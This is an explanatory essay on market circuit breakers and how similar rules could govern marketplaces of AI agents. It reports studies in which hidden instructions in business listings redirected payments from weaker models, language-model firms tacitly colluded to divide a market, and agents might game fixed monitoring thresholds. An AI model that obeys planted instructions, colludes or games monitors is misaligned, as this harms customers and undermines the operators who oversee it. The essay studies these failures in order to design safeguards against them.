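Since 2013, price bands have kept individual stocks from trading far from their recent price. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes, so a stock that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. For most other stocks the band is 10%, and some bands widen near the close. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

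Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading halts for 15 minutes, and it halts for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onward. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Regulators have had to change these levels several times, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). The original rules of 1988 halted trading when the Dow Jones index dropped 250 points, which was then 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen, and 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators later switched to percentages but started at 10%, so the 9% fall of 2010 did not trigger a halt. An agent marketplace that set its limit at a fixed 10,000 orders a minute would have to keep adjusting it in the same way.

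A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 also requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must catch orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The market as a whole did not fall far enough for a halt, so only checks at Knight could have stopped the orders early. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking such checks.

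### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts calmed the market without harming it. The group consisted of the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes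 of the opening, which left little earlier trading for comparison. Prices also tend to swing most just after the opening and settle down later, even without a halt.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares detailed trading records and finds mixed effects. Price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

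The halts also required close coordination. Before each one, staff from the stock and futures exchanges and their regulators joined a shared call that stayed open until trading had fully resumed. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 types of options. Even so, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

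### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in its main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on January 4, the first trading day. On January 7, the first pause began at 9:42 a.m. and trading ended for the day around 10:00, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016). The market was therefore open for only about three minutes between the two halts.

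The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. By then, prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since December 31 (BOFIT, *Weekly Review 1/2016*, 2016). A spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) also found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and that they delayed prices from adjusting to new information.

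### The rush to sell before a halt

A trading halt can prevent investors from selling while bad news keeps arriving. Those who fear this will sell beforehand, which pushes the price closer to the limit and gives others more reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect. China's limits were especially likely to cause it, since after the first pause a further fall of about two percentage points would halt trading until the next day.

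*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey) describes a mathematical model of this effect by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three colleagues, who also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Price swings and trading volume grew as the market approached a limit, and the swings grew faster the closer it came. This fits the theory, but large falls tend to make investors nervous even without a breaker.

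However, the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts. Studies of the Chinese data disagree about whether a magnet effect occurred there. The risk of a magnet effect probably depends on the design, and it is greatest when the limits are tight and close together.

Chen recommends wider limits in markets that normally swing more. He also wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder before the March 2020 halts. For agents, such signs could include a sudden rise in failed payments or cancelled orders. A rush to act before a published limit is reached could develop faster among agents, because a program can constantly calculate how close the limit is. A platform could reduce the incentive to rush by gradually slowing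 all orders as activity rises, instead of stopping everyone at a single limit.

### How sensible agents do harm together

Agents can exhaust a shared resource even if each takes only a little too much. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five language models share a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100. If each catches 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and catching 10 each the next month empties the lake.

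Even the best model in GovSim preserved its shared resources for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still manage shared resources poorly in some settings, such as the common computing budget in *Worse Together*.

Agents can also all choose the same option because they react sensibly to the same news, as the nine agents did when they chose service A and left service B idle. If 100 purchasing agents learn at the same moment that a supplier has cut its price, the supplier may run out of stock while its competitors have plenty.

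Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, is harder to recognize. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which pricing algorithms that learned independently settled above the competitive price. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying lower prices before finding out that a lower price would win customers. Forcing them to experiment more brings prices down. Such agents' messages would contain no agreement, so investigators have to look for evidence in prices and quantities.

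### Fast offers and manipulation in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. For example, a customer who valued a suitable meal at $40 and paid $20 gained $20, but lost $20 if the restaurant lacked the parking they had asked for.

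When the search gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents did worse with an ordinary search. In the restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5 times. If real agents behave this way, sellers will gain more from responding faster than from improving their products.

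Bansal and colleagues then let simulated businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it, and GPT-4.1 resisted most. Hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. Stronger models were generally harder to manipulate, but a marketplace also has to admit customers with weak agents. Unlike real fraudsters, the simulated businesses did not learn from failed attempts.

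### Rules that a shared platform can enforce

A platform can address these problems without seeing inside any agent.

| Rule | What it could prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for each firm | Overuse of a shared resource | Unused shares go to waste unless firms can trade them |
| Price that rises with demand | Overuse and crowding | Firms with more money get more |
| Delay before offers or news reach agents | Races to be first, simultaneous switching | Urgent purchases take longer |
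| Automatic pause | Fast chain reactions | Agents may rush to act before it |
| Monitoring for matching price moves | Tacit collusion | Sellers with the same rising costs also move together |

A quota of 10 tonnes per agent would have saved the lake in GovSim. In a real market, the quota would have to apply to each principal, not each agent, to withstand a Sybil attack. A price works better than a quota if agents' needs differ. Suppose a computing service can run 100 jobs an hour and receives 150. If it raises the price until 50 jobs wait for a quieter hour, the urgent jobs run first, provided their owners can afford it.

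To counter the bias toward fast offers, a marketplace could collect offers for one minute and show them together in random order. Fast sellers would lose their advantage, but an agent might still take the first offer listed. The platform could therefore also remove offers that don't meet the buyer's stated requirements and sort the rest by price. Bansal and colleagues did not test these remedies.

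A pause helps only if something changes during it. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause gave buyers time to return, and in 2020, 15-minute halts gave people time to consider the news. Agents that restart with the same models and data will probably make the same choices. An operator should therefore use a pause to correct faulty data, alert the agents' principals or require their approval for large orders.

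### A rule layer tested on language models

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties can stop language models from dividing a market. It used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each make two products, and each firm can make one of them more cheaply than its rival.

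The test is based on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a unit costs 40 or 50 to make and the price is 100 minus half the total output. These figures are enough to calculate the results of three production plans.

| Each firm's output | Price | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| 60 units of its cheaper product only (full division of the market) | 70 | 1,800 |
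| 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other | 57.5 | 1,438 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: firms had no special rules, the prompt forbade them to collude or divide the market, or a program checked public market data for signs of division and applied published penalties. The penalties started with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and a repeat offender could be suspended for several rounds. Firms that changed course could earn credits against their fines.

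As with an evaluator's bond, the average penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating. In the table, each firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. If the program detects this half the time, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs 315 on average, which is too little. A 75% fine costs 675 on average, which is enough.

Each condition had 90 runs, in which GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves or each other. The collusion score ranged from 0 to 4.

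| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban alone made little difference, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it than without it. Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models. They worked through enforcement as well as threat, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

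These results are weaker evidence of a benefit to customers, because the score measures how the firms divide the products, not what buyers pay. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the plan in the last row of the production table. This plan would count as severe collusion, even though the price is lower and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than with no rules, but the fines explain part of that difference.

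The program also checked for the same signs of division that the score measures, so a firm could improve its score by avoiding those signs, even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. A follow-up should measure prices and include a test for collusion that the enforcement program does not use.

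### What one platform cannot see or stop

A marketplace operator can monitor only its own traffic. If three marketplaces each allow a firm 10 units of a scarce part, the firm can buy 30. Sellers' agents may also meet on several marketplaces, and signs of collusion may appear only in the combined data. Competing marketplaces will be reluctant to share this data with each other, so a regulator or an independent body would have to collect it.

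An operator may also have little incentive to detect collusion. Suppose it takes a 10% commission on sales, and sellers collude to raise the price of a part from $100 to $120. If buyers then purchase 95 units instead of 100, sales grow from $10,000 to $11,400 and the commission from $1,000 to $1,140. The operator could lose money later if buyers leave for a cheaper site, but there may not be one. Outside auditors should therefore have access to the price data.

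Nobody can yet order a halt across agent platforms. US exchanges can stop together because they share one index, one set of limits and a regulator that approves their rules. Agents in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe have no such common authority. If one marketplace pauses, agents can move their orders to another and overload it.

A company that supplies the model behind many agents could stop them all by switching the model off. That would also stop agents that book hospital appointments or pay wages, and it would leave agents on other models running. It would be better for large marketplaces to agree on common warning signs, a shared emergency channel and rules for who may call a halt and for how long. They would also have to rehearse a halt. US exchanges take part in regular tests, but some options still traded after the halts began in 2020.

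### Markets with a boundary

*Virtual Agent Economies*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, proposes markets for agents with a controlled boundary around them. If the boundary were sealed, a crash among agents could not spread to the human economy. A partly open boundary would let goods and money pass only under certain conditions. The paper also suggests giving each user's agent the same starting budget to bid for scarce resources, so that richer users cannot simply outbid everyone else. *Distributional AGI Safety*, also from 2025, adds identities that agents cannot forge, records that resist tampering, and circuit breakers.

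The boundary between the agent market and the wider economy limits the market's usefulness as well as its dangers. An agent that buys real servers must spend real money, so most of the trade that firms want has to cross the boundary. An operator could let small orders through and hold large ones for review, but many small orders can do as much damage as a large one. Firms may also prefer a competing market with fewer restrictions unless the law or their insurers require a boundary.

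Equal budgets would not ensure equal results either. A firm could obtain several budgets through a Sybil attack. A user with a better model could also get more for the same budget, since Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which some models obtained much better deals than others.

Whoever runs the boundary would also decide which agents and payments may cross it. The boundary would therefore need public criteria and an independent appeals process, just as Cloudflare's list of signed agents needs them.
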